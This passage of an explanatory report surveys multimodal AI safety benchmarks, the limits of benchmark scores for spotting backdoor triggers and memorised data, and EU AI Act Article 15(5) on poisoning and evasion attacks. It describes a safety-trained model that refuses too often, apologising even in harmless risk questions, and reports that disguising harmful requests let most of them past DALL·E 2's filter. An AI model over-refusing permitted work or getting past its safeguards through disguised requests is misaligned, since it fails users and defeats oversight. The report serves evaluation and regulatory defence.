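| FARECLIP | 45.4 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| ETA | 74.1 | 32.1 | 51.1 |

VLGuard almost eliminated successful jailbreaks but did little for adversarial robustness, and FARECLIP had the opposite strengths. VLGuard trains the model itself to refuse, and this caused false alarms. The model often began with an apology even when someone asked it to identify a risk in a harmless setting. An operator can change a separate detector's threshold in minutes, whereas correcting a model that refuses too often may take more training. Zhang and colleagues' own method combines the FARECLIP encoder with safety examples that include written reasoning, and raised the average score from 48.5 to 69.7.

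The other large benchmark, *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also covers text-to-image models. It tests safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and performance on unfamiliar kinds of input. In the safety tests, the average rate of harmful output ranged from 11.7% to 30.6% for text-to-image models, and from 1.4% (GPT-4V) to 62.1% (LLaVA) for models that answer in text.

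Xu and colleagues' results support checking both inputs and outputs. DALL·E 2 let through 61.7% of plainly harmful requests and produced harmful pictures for 12.8%. When the researchers disguised the requests as innocent ones, 88.1% got through, but only 6.9% led to harmful pictures. Counting only refusals would therefore make the disguised requests seem more dangerous than the plain ones.

The privacy tests cover both phases. For inference, Xu and colleagues collected 1,816 recent street views and asked models where each was taken. GPT-4o named the right country for 98.2%, the city for 60.2% and the ZIP code for 27.1%. For the training phase, they used 1,000 LAION image-text pairs involving people and found that text-to-image models had memorised particular celebrities, objects and watermarks.

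Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, ran a similar benchmark on 23 models that process video. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first overall, but 21st on unfamiliar kinds of video and 12th on adversarial robustness. An operator choosing a model should therefore look at the score for the fault that matters in the intended job.

#### Why a good score can't certify the data

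A benchmark can reveal a fault that began in the data, as the memorised watermarks show, but a good score doesn't prove that the data is clean. If a backdoor's trigger is a bumper sticker that appears in one photograph in a million, a test with 23,000 randomly chosen photographs has about a 2.3% chance of including it, and even if it did, one wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

Memorisation tests have a similar limit. If a test of 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs found no memorised samples, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 1.2 million pairs in a dataset of 400 million. Testing more pairs would lower this upper bound, but would still cover only the extraction methods the testers had thought of.

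Two datasets can also produce models with the same score even though only one contains images of strangers' passports. The score doesn't show whether the developer had the right to hold those images. Certifying the data requires access to the samples and to records of where they came from, as well as tests of the model.

### What Article 15(5) requires

The EU AI Act covers several of these checks for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" model flaws and the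 attacks in the table.

| Attack named in Article 15(5) | Meaning | Where the best evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training dataset | The dataset before training |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pretrained components used in training | The downloaded weights and their supplier's records |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | The input, with the output as a second check |
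| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined further; membership inference and data extraction are likely examples | The dataset, tests of the finished model and patterns in the request log |

The paragraph doesn't set a detection rate or a false positive rate, and the phrase "where appropriate" means a provider need not use every measure in every system. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the measures of accuracy it used, but not to publish the error rates of its poisoning filter.

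Paragraph 5 concerns attacks, so it mostly leaves out unintended faults such as the assessors' bias and the accidental birthday-cake trigger in CC3M. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults more generally. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later operations. Monitoring many outputs over time would help them do this.

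These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation, the Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which also include credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

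The insurer's assistant would probably not be high-risk. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, while the assistant judges damage to cars. The insurer could still use Article 15(5) as a checklist.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *prEN 18282*, to support Article 15(5). The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each kind of attack. It also has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, on what testers should assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. If the EU cites the final standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

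In the draft, CEN-CENELEC accepts that no provider can remove every risk. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider could use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. For a detector, a useful justification would include both error rates, the number of clean and bad samples used to measure them, and the expected number of false alarms at the system's actual request volume.
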